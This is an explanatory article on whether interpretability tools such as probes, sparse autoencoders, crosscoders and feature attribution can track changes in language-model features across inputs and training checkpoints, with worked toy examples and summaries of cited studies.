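# Whether interpretability methods can track how features in language models change across inputs and during training

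## What a feature is and the ways it can change

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how their internal workings produce their behaviour. In language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers often look for *features*. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that represents something a person can name, such as French text or a refusal to answer. Researchers find and test features with tools such as probes, sparse autoencoders and feature attribution. They have mostly built these tools to study one fully trained model, on the working assumption that its features are fixed.

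In a long conversation, a feature can become active, fade, and come back as the subject changes. During training, features form, change and sometimes disappear. People who monitor a model in use, or rely on an old finding after the developer has trained the model further, need to know whether interpretability methods can track these changes. That depends a good deal on which aspect of the feature has changed.

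### From tokens to hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dominant design is the transformer. It starts by looking up a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for each token in the text, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "bank" can pick up information from "river" earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector: each adds its output to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a running sum:

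new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

The *hidden state* is the vector for one token at one layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, which mostly reweights the terms.) A matrix called the readout turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities for the next token.

The numbers in these matrices are the model's weights, and training sets them. The model predicts the next token of some text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. During training, developers save *checkpoints*, each of which is a copy of all the weights at one training step. A few groups publish theirs. Pythia, a family of open models trained on public data, comes with intermediate checkpoints,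 so outsiders can repeat an analysis at many points in the same training run.

### Why people picture features as directions

Researchers use the word "feature" for several different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a single neuron, a direction in the space of hidden states, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that carries out some computation). The word can also refer to either an internal pattern or what that pattern stands for, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the vehicle and the content. Barez and colleagues tie the two together by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activity predicts a concept and causally influences whether the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. Many published "features" meet only the predictive half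 of this definition.

Single neurons turned out to be poor candidates, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of all the numbers in the hidden state, often does better. The classic illustration, which *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats, comes from word vectors: subtracting the vector for "women" from the vector for "men" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". One offset seems to carry gender regardless of the word. If many concepts work this way, a hidden state h is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions:

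h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature on the current token. Under a further hypothesis, superposition, models encode more features than the hidden state has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so they interfere slightly.

Barez and colleagues call the linear picture a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite features that lie on curved surfaces and others that spread over several interacting subspaces. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a claim that a concept has a linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, a location inside it, a definition of the feature and a dataset. On that view, whether a direction found at one checkpoint still represents the same concept at the next has to be tested separately.

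### The tools

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from hidden states. To build one for French, a researcher collects hidden states from French and English sentences and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

score = w·h + b

comes out positive for French and negative for English. (The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.) Good accuracy shows that a simple rule can recover the property from the hidden state. It does not show that the model makes any use of the property, since later layers may never read it, and the fit may rest on something that merely goes along with the property, such as word frequency. One common check is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels and see how much worse it does. A researcher who moves to a new context or checkpoint can keep w and b as they were, which makes a frozen probe, or fit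 them again, which makes a refitted one.

The *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no labels. Its encoder turns each hidden state h into a long list z of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the hidden state by adding up one vector, the decoder direction, for each nonzero entry. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

where ĥ is the rebuilt state, the entries of z are zero or positive, and λ sets the price of using them. The error term pushes towards a faithful copy, and the penalty pushes towards few active entries. Each entry is a *dictionary feature*, and researchers give it a name afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is active. The penalty has a side effect for anyone measuring strength: it pulls the values of z below what they should be, a problem called shrinkage. Some newer variants avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest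 entries. Crosscoders, which fit one shared dictionary to several layers, models or checkpoints at once, are a further extension.

*Feature attribution* scores how much each input token or internal feature contributed to a particular output. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes several families of methods. The simplest deletes a token and records how the output changes. Gradient methods compute the derivative of the output with respect to each input, and a large derivative means the output is sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients refines this by adding up the derivatives along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one, though researchers have not settled how to choose the reference. Different methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction, so a difference between two scores is informative only if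 the same method produced both.

*Ablation* and *steering* intervene on the model. To ablate a direction w, researchers subtract from the hidden state whatever part lies along it:

h − (w·h / w·w) w

To ablate a feature, researchers remove it from the hidden state h, run the rest of the model, and see what the output loses. To steer, they add a multiple of some direction v, giving h + αv, and see what the output gains. A popular choice of v is the average hidden state on texts that show a behaviour minus the average on texts that do not; researchers have used such vectors to make models refuse more or less often. Both tests give causal evidence, but it is incomplete. An ablation may change nothing only because the model has another way to produce the same answer, and a steering vector can work by disturbing several features at once.

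### Four kinds of change

For example, a model might have a hidden state with just two numbers, h = (3, 1), at the French word "maison". A "French text" feature lies along the direction (1, 0) and has strength 3, while an unrelated feature lies along (0, 1) and has strength 1. A probe for French with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 gives a score of 1×3 + 0×1 − 2 = 1, which is positive, so it correctly classifies the word as French. If the readout weights for the next token "est" are (2, 0), that token's score is 2×3 + 0×1 = 6.

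**Strength.** The feature's strength drops from 3 to 1. The hidden state becomes (1, 1), the probe's score falls to −1, and the score for "est" falls to 2. The probe has detected a real change, but its score turned negative partly because of the threshold set by b. A drop from 3 to 2.5 would have left the score positive.

**Direction.** Now the French feature keeps its strength of 3, but further training swaps the two features' directions, so that French lies along (0, 1) and the unrelated feature along (1, 0). The hidden state is (1, 3). The frozen probe again gives −1, as it did when the feature had weakened, so its score alone can't distinguish a weaker feature from one that has changed direction. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) gives 3 − 2 = 1 and shows that the feature is as strong as before.

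*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), a study of why networks lose old skills while learning new ones, makes much the same separation. It also lets each feature vector grow or shrink as well as rotate, apart from how strongly a given input activates it. A clean rotation like the one above does harm only because the later layers still read the old direction, so updating the readout from (2, 0) to (0, 2) restores the score of 6. A rotation towards another feature is worse because it mixes the two. If French turns only part of the way, to (0.6, 0.8), while the unrelated feature stays at (0, 1), the hidden state is (1.8, 3.4). Reading it along the French direction then gives 3.8 instead of the true strength of 3, because the reading includes part of the unrelated feature's activation. The paper's measure of how much of the space a feature has to itself falls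 from 1 to about 0.61. A suitably tilted linear probe can still undo the mixing with two features in two dimensions, but no set of linear probes can do so for all features when there are more features than dimensions.

**Response.** The direction stays at (1, 0), but the feature starts to respond to Spanish as well as French. At "maison", the state is still (3, 1) and the score is still 1. At the Spanish word "casa", the state changes from (0, 1) to (3, 1), and the score rises from −2 to 1. A researcher who tested only French sentences would conclude that the feature had not changed.

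**Effect.** This time the later layers change, while the hidden states stay the same on every input. The readout weights for "est" go from (2, 0) to (0, 2), so the French feature no longer contributes to that token's score. The probe's score is 1 before and after the change. Ablation does detect the change. Removing the French direction leaves a hidden state of (0, 1), which lowered the score for "est" from 6 to 0 before the change, but afterwards the score stays at 2. Attribution also detects it, because strength times gradient falls from 3×2 = 6 to 3×0 = 0.

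In real models, a feature's response often doesn't match its effect, so a feature that responds to French may not promote French words. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 dictionary features from every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use the 20 vocabulary tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, the researchers boosted the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely those tokens became.

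Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero, and strong steering with it made the model just repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Most features in early layers resembled the first, and most in late layers resembled the second. The input score counts only responses to the tokens a feature promotes, so the layer 22 feature may still respond to other tokens. The low scores on both measures in the middle layers may likewise result more from how the measures are defined than from the features themselves.

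Keeping only features with high output scores made steering two to three times as effective. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that descriptions based on the inputs that most strongly activate a feature are generally worse at capturing its effect on the output than descriptions based on the output itself. So if a label still fits a feature's inputs after more training, that is poor evidence that the feature's effect on the output has stayed the same.

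### Change across inputs and change across training

When a user talks to a deployed model, the weights are normally fixed, and hidden states differ from token to token because the text differs. On the linear picture, only the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on should vary, while the directions and the rule that determines which texts activate which feature stay constant. Even so, the same feature at the same strength can determine the next token in one prompt and make no difference in another, because later layers are not linear and attention depends on the context. A property that a person would call by one name, such as "this statement is false", can also activate one feature in a short question and a different one late in a long conversation. A probe fitted on short questions would then fail in the long conversation even though the weights had not changed.

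Training changes the weights, and all four kinds of change can happen together. The hidden states for the same text also change, which researchers call *representation drift*. Some of this drift has no effect on the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues explain that the running sum of hidden states has no special axes, so the whole space can rotate without altering the computation, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it rotate too. In the small example, a quarter turn takes the state (3, 1) to (−1, 3) and the readout weights (2, 0) to (0, 2). The score for "est" is still 6. The frozen probe has not rotated, so it now gives −3, its worst reading so far, even though the model behaves identically.

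### Where the question came from

Naomi Saphra (2023), in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient, argued that researchers misread finished models when they ignore how the models developed. She compared this to how Europeans for centuries saw a bird raising a cuckoo's chick as a generous host, until evolutionary history made it clear that the bird was being tricked. A researcher who finds a neat attention pattern or a selective neuron in a finished network can similarly invent a purpose for it, when the structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave much like n-gram models, which predict from the last few words alone, and they learn richer linguistic patterns later, so there are many opportunities for early structures to remain after they stop being useful. In the small example, a vestigial feature is one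 that a probe still reads as well as ever but that no longer affects the output.

Saphra's example is syntax. Words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical tree tend to have similar representations, which could mean that the model builds such trees, or only that words like "football" and "match" often occur side by side. Saphra found better support for the first explanation in how models learn. They encode local information first, and they learn long-distance dependencies more easily when these can build on short, familiar phrases. She also described nearly misreading her own results. She and her co-authors had trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the classifiers fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might just have been runs that were slower to reach the other. They had to look at several checkpoints to see that the models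 at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, although some other models did cross over.

In the essay, Saphra accepted that a finished model is enough to show that certain neurons activate in the presence of certain properties, or that some information remains accessible. She also noted that causal claims need interventions, however many checkpoints one has examined. Her argument therefore applies most strongly to claims about what a feature is for and where it came from. It does not undermine the claim that a probe can detect French from layer 10 at the checkpoint tested.

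Zhao and colleagues took up the argument in a survey the same year, listing a "shift from snapshot explainability to temporal analysis" among the open research challenges. Their example was a study that found a syntactic attention pattern appearing abruptly during pretraining. Two years later, *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) still listed the neglect of training dynamics as a gap. It covers the point in about a sentence, within an item that also covers ethics, and uses the same syntactic example, so it repeats the earlier complaint more than it reassesses the literature.

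More recent statements are firmer. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call models "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and observe that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single checkpoint. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field has generally prioritized describing learned mechanisms over explaining how they form. Barez and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, although they also filled a long chapter with work that does not. Saphra, Biderman and Barez each co-wrote both the position paper and the November survey.

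Saphra's remedy was to run the same analysis on several checkpoints, which she said involves "very little overhead". This may take little computing, but matching the results is harder. As Barez and colleagues point out, a feature found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another, and a probe or sparse autoencoder trained at one checkpoint works less well at the next. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as the same feature before they can say how it has changed.

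## Theory: what each method assumes stays the same

Each of these tools has part of that decision built in. A probe holds one direction constant, a sparse autoencoder penalizes active entries at the same rate at every token, and a crosscoder uses a single firing pattern for all checkpoints. If what a tool holds constant actually changes, the tool either misses the change or shows it as a different kind of change. The small example from the previous section is enough to derive most of this. In it, French text lies along (1, 0), an unrelated feature lies along (0, 1), and the hidden state at "maison" is (3, 1).

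### What happens to a frozen probe

Suppose further training moves every hidden state in the same way, to

h′ = Ah + t

The matrix A can rotate, stretch or tilt the space, and the vector t shifts it. Together they make an affine map. On the new state, the frozen probe gives

w·h′ + b = w·(Ah + t) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + (b + w·t)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. The right-hand side is the score that a different probe, with direction Aᵀw and offset b + w·t, would have given on the old states. In effect, training has replaced the probe without anyone touching it.

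For the quarter turn that takes (3, 1) to (−1, 3), t is zero and Aᵀw is (0, −1). The French probe now measures the unrelated feature with its sign reversed, which explains the score of −1 − 2 = −3 in the previous section. This score contains no information about French, since it would be the same if the French feature were ten times as strong.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give the probe that keeps the old scores:

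w′ = A⁻ᵀw and b′ = b − w′·t

Here A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of Aᵀ. Putting w′ and b′ into the probe formula makes A and t cancel, which leaves w·h + b. For a rotation, A⁻ᵀ equals A, so the probe rotates with the states. Its weight vector becomes (0, 1), and its score is again 3 − 2 = 1.

If every state instead shifts by (−2, 0), "maison" ends up at (1, 1) and the frozen probe gives −1, as it did when the French feature weakened. But the shift also lowers the score on every English token by 2, which a weaker French feature would not do. Checking scores on text that lacks the property therefore helps distinguish the two cases.

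In tilting, the least intuitive case, the French feature stays at (1, 0) while the unrelated one moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The state at "maison" is now (4, 1), the frozen probe gives 2, and the probe that restores the old score of 1 is (1, −1). The probe has turned by 45 degrees, although the French direction hasn't moved and steering along (1, 0) still adds only French. Yao and colleagues give the general rule that a steering direction v becomes Av while a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. A researcher who tracks a feature by comparing probe directions across checkpoints could therefore report that it turned a long way when it hadn't moved.

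### Why a turned direction may change nothing

The quarter turn in the earlier example leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if the weights that read from and write to the hidden state turn with it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves this for any rotation, across a whole transformer. The rescaling step between layers doesn't break the result, because it divides each state by its length, which a rotation preserves. Some models also subtract the average of the state's entries at that step. This subtraction depends on the axes, but engineers can first move it into the neighbouring weight matrices.

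Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to compress models. They rotated the hidden states so that the least important axes came last, then removed those axes. This cut up to 25% of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) starts from the models' behaviour instead. Suppose two models give every token the same score on every input. A vocabulary is much larger than a hidden state, so if the readout has no redundant columns, the scores determine the final hidden state. Each model's final state is then a linear function of the same scores, so the two models' final states are linear functions of each other. If the readout also has offsets, the states may differ by a shift as well, which makes the relation affine. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) contains an earlier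 proof of this kind for a broad family of models. At the last layer, a frozen probe can therefore fail on a model that behaves identically, but a well-fitted new linear probe will do as well as the old one. Lee and Kondor's theorem does not extend to earlier layers, where most probing takes place.

Neither proof shows that training moves hidden states in such a harmless way. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that frozen probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. An affine map fitted without labels restored them, but rotation alone recovered only about half of the drift. The rest must have involved stretching or tilting, which the rotation theorem doesn't cover.

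The same algebra affects how researchers compare directions. According to Yao and colleagues, rotation, shifting and uniform scaling all preserve angles between two features at one checkpoint, but only rotation and shifting preserve lengths and distances. The angle between a feature's old direction and its new one can change under rotation, so the quarter turn gives 90 degrees even if the model behaves exactly as before. Ordinary attention heads compare "query" and "key" vectors, and a change to the key weights can cancel any invertible change to the query weights, leaving the output the same. In that space, even the angle between two directions at a single checkpoint can therefore change without affecting what the model computes.

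### What refitting leaves open

Refitting a probe at each checkpoint removes the dependence on coordinates, but the new probe can use any direction that predicts the label, so it may rely on a different cue from the old one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked a frozen probe and a refitted probe while a model underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792. The paper rightly rejects the interpretation that the refitted probe's drop of 0.072 is lost information and the frozen probe's additional drop of 0.078 is rotation. The refitted probe may have replaced a lost cue with another one, and the property may still be present in a form that no linear probe can recover.

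A probe responds to only one direction, whether it is frozen or refitted. Lee and Kondor use the term "probe-invisible subspace" for the directions that no probe in a set responds to. For the French probe, this subspace is the line along (0, 1), so the unrelated feature could grow from 1 to 50 without affecting the score. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) raises the same problem for comparisons between models. A direction fitted to labels can stay fixed when the rest of the representation reorganises, and it can also turn when nothing else changes. The paper therefore also measures how far each example's hidden state has moved, without using labels, but this measure picks up harmless rotations too.

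### Sparse autoencoders and the order of tokens

Each entry in an SAE's code is effectively a probe whose negative scores are set to zero. An SAE frozen at one checkpoint therefore has the same problem as a frozen probe when applied to the next. Yao and colleagues show that suitably changing the encoder and decoder would preserve all the codes, but the reconstruction error would become A(h − ĥ), and only a rotation preserves the length of every such error. If training stretches the space, a newly fitted SAE may learn a different dictionary only because some errors now add more to the loss.

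Within a single text the weights do not change, and a different assumption matters. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, derived it from the training objective, which adds up one term per token:

Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖² + λ Σₜ R(zₜ)

Here zₜ is the code at token t and R is the sparsity penalty. Minimising this sum is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under a statistical model in which, before anyone has looked at the hidden states,

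P(z₁, z₂, z₃, …) ∝ exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × exp(−λR(z₃)) × …

This expression is the prior. It is a product with one identical factor per token, so the codes at different tokens are independent and the number of active features follows the same distribution throughout the text. An SAE that keeps the k largest entries uses exactly k at each token. Shuffling all the tokens' hidden states leaves the loss unchanged, so the objective ignores their order. Lubana and colleagues found, however, that real hidden states take up more dimensions later in a text and are largely predictable from what came before.

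Data can outweigh the prior. If fifty tokens in a row are French, an SAE can activate its French entry on all of them. But its training objective doesn't reward continuity, so when two codes reconstruct a state about equally well, the objective doesn't favour the one more similar to the previous token's code.

Limiting the number of active entries causes a more specific problem, which Lubana and colleagues call support switching. Suppose the hidden states near some point can vary in m independent ways, and the SAE uses K entries at a time. If K is smaller than m and the reconstruction error is low, at least two of these states must use different sets of entries. If they all used the same K entries, every reconstruction would lie in a flat region of K dimensions, which can't follow variation in m dimensions, so the error would be high.

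The main text of the paper also includes the case K = m, but the proof does not. That case has a simple counterexample, in which one entry follows states along a straight line without any switching. The proposition also does not specify how close together the two states are. Over a small enough region, the variation that the SAE misses adds very little to its error.

Earlier work found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose Monday is at (3, 0) and the other days are spaced evenly around the circle, so that Tuesday is at about (1.87, 2.35). Suppose the distance from the centre also varies, perhaps because some sentences are more clearly about dates than others. The states then vary in two ways, angle and distance, so m = 2. If the SAE can use only one entry per token, a Monday entry along (1, 0) misses 61% of Tuesday's squared length, so Tuesday needs its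 own entry.

When a text moves from Monday to Tuesday, one dictionary feature switches off and another switches on. The model's hidden states for Monday and Tuesday are fairly close (a cosine of 0.62), and those for Monday and Thursday are almost opposite (−0.90), but no two days share an active dictionary feature. The model still represents the order of the week, but someone reading the features one at a time would not find it. For the same reason, a sudden switch between features is weak evidence that the model's own state changed suddenly. Lubana and colleagues designed an alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, which first separates out the part of each state that can be predicted from context.

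### Crosscoders and the shared code

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced crosscoders at Anthropic in a note they labelled preliminary. A year later, two groups applied them to checkpoints from pretraining: Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, and Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*. For two checkpoints, with hidden states h₁ and h₂ at the same token, the equations are

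z = ReLU(W₁h₁ + W₂h₂ + b)

ĥ₁ = D₁z + b₁

ĥ₂ = D₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The code z is the same for both checkpoints, but each has its own decoder matrix, D₁ or D₂, whose columns are the decoder directions. Training minimises

‖h₁ − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h₂ − ĥ₂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ(‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

where d₁ᵢ and d₂ᵢ are the directions of dictionary feature i at the two checkpoints. More checkpoints only make the sums longer.

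The length of a decoder direction serves as the feature's strength at that checkpoint. If the second checkpoint has no such feature, any length in d₂ᵢ makes the reconstruction worse and adds to the penalty, so training pushes it towards zero. The lengths have to appear in the penalty because the crosscoder could otherwise avoid it by shrinking z and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate. A common summary is the relative decoder norm,

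‖d₂ᵢ‖ / (‖d₁ᵢ‖ + ‖d₂ᵢ‖)

which is near 0 for a feature found only at the first checkpoint, near 1 for one found only at the second, and 0.5 for one equally strong at both.

A crosscoder can represent rotation. For the quarter turn, the French feature has z = 3 with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the unrelated feature has z = 1 with directions (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The crosscoder then reconstructs both (3, 1) and (−1, 3) exactly. It can also represent a feature that weakens by half on every token, by making the feature's second direction half as long.

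A single crosscoder feature cannot represent a change in which tokens a feature responds to. The strength of feature i is the product of zᵢ, which depends only on the token, and a decoder length, which depends only on the checkpoint. The ratio between its strengths at two tokens is therefore the same at every checkpoint. Suppose the French feature starts to respond to Spanish, so that its strength at "casa" rises from 0 to 3 while its strength at "maison" stays at 3. The ratio of the first strength to the second then changes from 0 to 1, which no single crosscoder feature can fit.

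One option is to split the feature in two. The first part is active on French at both checkpoints. The second is active on Spanish, and its decoder direction has zero length at the first checkpoint. This fits perfectly, but it looks as though a separate Spanish feature emerged. The other option is a single blurred feature. Ignoring the penalty, the best such feature has a strength of about 2.2 on "maison" and 1.3 on "casa" at the first checkpoint, and 3.5 and 2.2 at the second. Its decoder direction grows by 62% between the checkpoints, although the model's response to French has not changed, and it wrongly shows some response to Spanish at the first checkpoint. Splitting has the lower loss here, so one would expect blurring mainly when the dictionary has too few entries.

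*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, another preliminary note from Anthropic, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that features which appear in only one model tend to be active on more tokens and to mix several meanings, so they should be interpreted with care. Decoder length can also mislead. *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders fitted across layers, found that decoder lengths were spread evenly over the layers even though only one or two layers on average drove each feature's activation. The same can happen with checkpoints, because the encoder equation allows W₁h₁ to supply nearly all of z while both decoder directions are long.

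Decoder length also doesn't measure a feature's effect on the model's output. If only the readout changes, that effect can change while the hidden states and decoder directions stay the same. Bayazit and colleagues therefore replace the lengths in the ratio above with each feature's estimated effect on the model's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. They estimate this effect with integrated gradients, so their measure has the same limits as other attribution methods.

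### Three definitions of the same feature

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) matches dictionary features across checkpoints by index. The method trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then starts each later checkpoint's SAE from the previous one's weights. Entry 512 at one checkpoint then counts as the same feature as entry 512 at the next. With this warm start, later SAEs can need less than a twentieth of the usual training steps.

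Xu and colleagues justify this with a continuity theorem. If the gradient's length is at most G, and the hidden states move by at most L times as much as the weights, then a training step with learning rate η moves the hidden states by at most ηLG. A small enough learning rate keeps this below any chosen ε. But the bound covers only a single step of plain gradient descent, and the 154 public checkpoints of each Pythia model are more than 900 steps apart on average. Xu and colleagues accept that real training may depart from the theorem's assumptions. Even if the hidden states move smoothly, an SAE entry can change meaning, and some did during the run. The index alone isn't enough to tell whether the model's feature changed or the entry came to represent a different one.

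A crosscoder identifies features by their shared code, so a feature counts as the same at two checkpoints if one firing pattern serves for both, however much its direction has changed. This avoids the reuse problem, but by definition it rules out any real change in a feature's firing pattern.

The remaining option is to fit a separate SAE at each checkpoint, run them all on the same text, and pair the dictionary features whose firing patterns correlate best. A feature's direction can then change freely, and its firing pattern can change somewhat. How much the firing pattern differs between checkpoints depends on the test text. Suppose the French feature has come to respond equally strongly to Spanish. If 10 of every 100 test tokens are French and 10 are Spanish, the old and new patterns have a correlation of 0.67. The correlation rises to 0.95 with only one Spanish token per 100, and to 1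 with none. A poor match is evidence of change only if two SAEs fitted to the same checkpoint would match better.

Xu and colleagues use something close to this definition in another part of their study. They take the 25 tokens that most strongly activate a feature at the final checkpoint, trace the hidden states of those tokens back through training, and measure how much more alike they are than the states of random tokens. This shows when a surviving feature formed, but it leaves out features that the model formed and then lost, because those have no top tokens at the final checkpoint.

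The result can depend on how a study defines feature identity. When the French feature spreads to Spanish, a warm start would probably show one feature with a new meaning, a crosscoder would show an old feature and a new one, and matching would show either, depending on the text and the cut-off. Counts of features that "emerge" or "disappear" are hard to compare across studies that use different definitions. The table lists the corresponding choices for each method.

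| Method | What it fixes | What can vary | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Direction, offset and labelled property | Score at each token | Whether the feature weakened or the coordinates moved; anything outside its one direction |
| Refitted probe | Labelled property and linear form | Direction and offset | Whether the new probe relies on the same cue; whether the model uses the property |
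| SAE applied along a text | Dictionary; the same sparsity rule at every token | Which entries are active, and how strongly | Continuity between tokens; gradual movement that needs more entries than the budget allows |
| SAE refitted from a warm start | Index of each entry | Direction and firing pattern | Whether a feature changed meaning or the SAE reused its entry |
| Crosscoder | One firing pattern for all checkpoints | Direction and length at each checkpoint | A change in which tokens activate a feature, which appears as splitting or blurring |
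| Separate SAEs matched by firing pattern | Test text and cut-off for a match | Direction, and firing pattern up to the cut-off | Changes on kinds of text missing from the test |
| Feature attribution | Output to explain and reference input | Contribution of each token or feature | Changes that do not affect the chosen output |

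## Experiments in which the true change is known

The table above lists what each method should miss in theory. To test a tool in practice, researchers need to know what changed so they can check the tool's answer, and the surest way to know is to make the change themselves. They can write a text that gives familiar words new relations to each other, or train a model on data from which they have removed a rule. Such an experiment can show whether a tool detects a particular change, but not how common that change is in normally trained models.

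### New relations between familiar words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave ordinary words new neighbours within a single prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. Starting from one word, they repeatedly moved to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour and recorded each word they reached. This list was the whole prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The prompt never described the grid, but each word was a grid neighbour of the one before. The model's weights stayed fixed, so any change in a word's hidden states came from the prompt.

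For each word, the researchers averaged the hidden states at its occurrences in the last 50 tokens. They then compared these averages with the grid using the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbouring words:

E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all neighbouring pairs i, j

Suppose four words form a ring (apple, bird, sand, math and back to apple) and each hidden state has two numbers. At first apple is at (0, 0), bird at (1, 1), sand at (1, 0) and math at (0, 1). The squared distances around the ring are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the energy, which is their sum, is 6. If bird and sand swap hidden states, all four squared distances are 1 and the energy falls to 4. The paper counts each pair twice, which doubles both energies.

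The energy also falls if the hidden states shrink. Halving every distance in the first arrangement lowers it from 6 to 1.5 without rearranging the words. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, avoid this by dividing the energy by the sum over all pairs, which is 8 in both arrangements. The swap then lowers this ratio from 0.75 to 0.5, and shrinking leaves it unchanged. Park and colleagues repeated their analysis on standardised hidden states and got similar but noisier curves.

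As the text grew longer, the energy fell, and the 16 averages at layer 26 began to form a grid when plotted along their first two principal components, the two directions in which they varied most. Accuracy, measured as the total probability the model gave to valid next words, rose slowly at first and then steeply. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the steep rise, which took more text to begin on larger grids. Early layers kept more of the words' ordinary meanings. On one ring that put "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two words were still close together at layer 6 but far apart at layer 26.

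Pretrained meaning was harder to override when the words already had a familiar order. Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order and gave a model text that followed the ring. The first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth. But with enough text, the model predicted the next day according to the scrambled ring. A researcher who looked only at the usual plot of the first two components would have wrongly concluded that the text had changed nothing.

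### Does the model use the grid?

Researchers know which grid produced the text, but not how the model makes its predictions. Park and colleagues suggested that it first infers the layout and then uses it. They also considered plain copying, in which the model repeats words it has already seen next to the current one. Their formula for copying after a single earlier sighting gives about 87% accuracy after 100 tokens on a ring of 50 words, and Llama's accuracy did not follow that curve. But a copying mechanism that needs many sightings would also start slowly.

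*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a reply from the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, argues for such a mechanism. An induction circuit consists of two types of attention head, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the next position. Induction heads then attend to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word, and make the model more likely to predict them. Every step of the walk leads to a neighbour, so a copied word is always a valid next step.

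The post tested this by ablation. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to about 0.30. Removing 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 0.85. The grid disappeared from the plot without the previous-token heads but remained without the induction heads, so a clear grid does not guarantee accurate predictions.

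According to the post, the grid is a by-product of these previous-token heads, which mix each word's hidden state with that of a neighbour. The four-word ring shows how this could work. Suppose the words' hidden states start with length 1 and at right angles to each other, so that the squared distance between any two is 2. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours. The squared distance is then 1 between neighbours and still 2 between opposite words, as it is between the corners of a square with sides of length 1. One round of averaging has put the words in a ring, though no step computes the overall layout. In the post, doing the same with 16 random vectors produced a grid.

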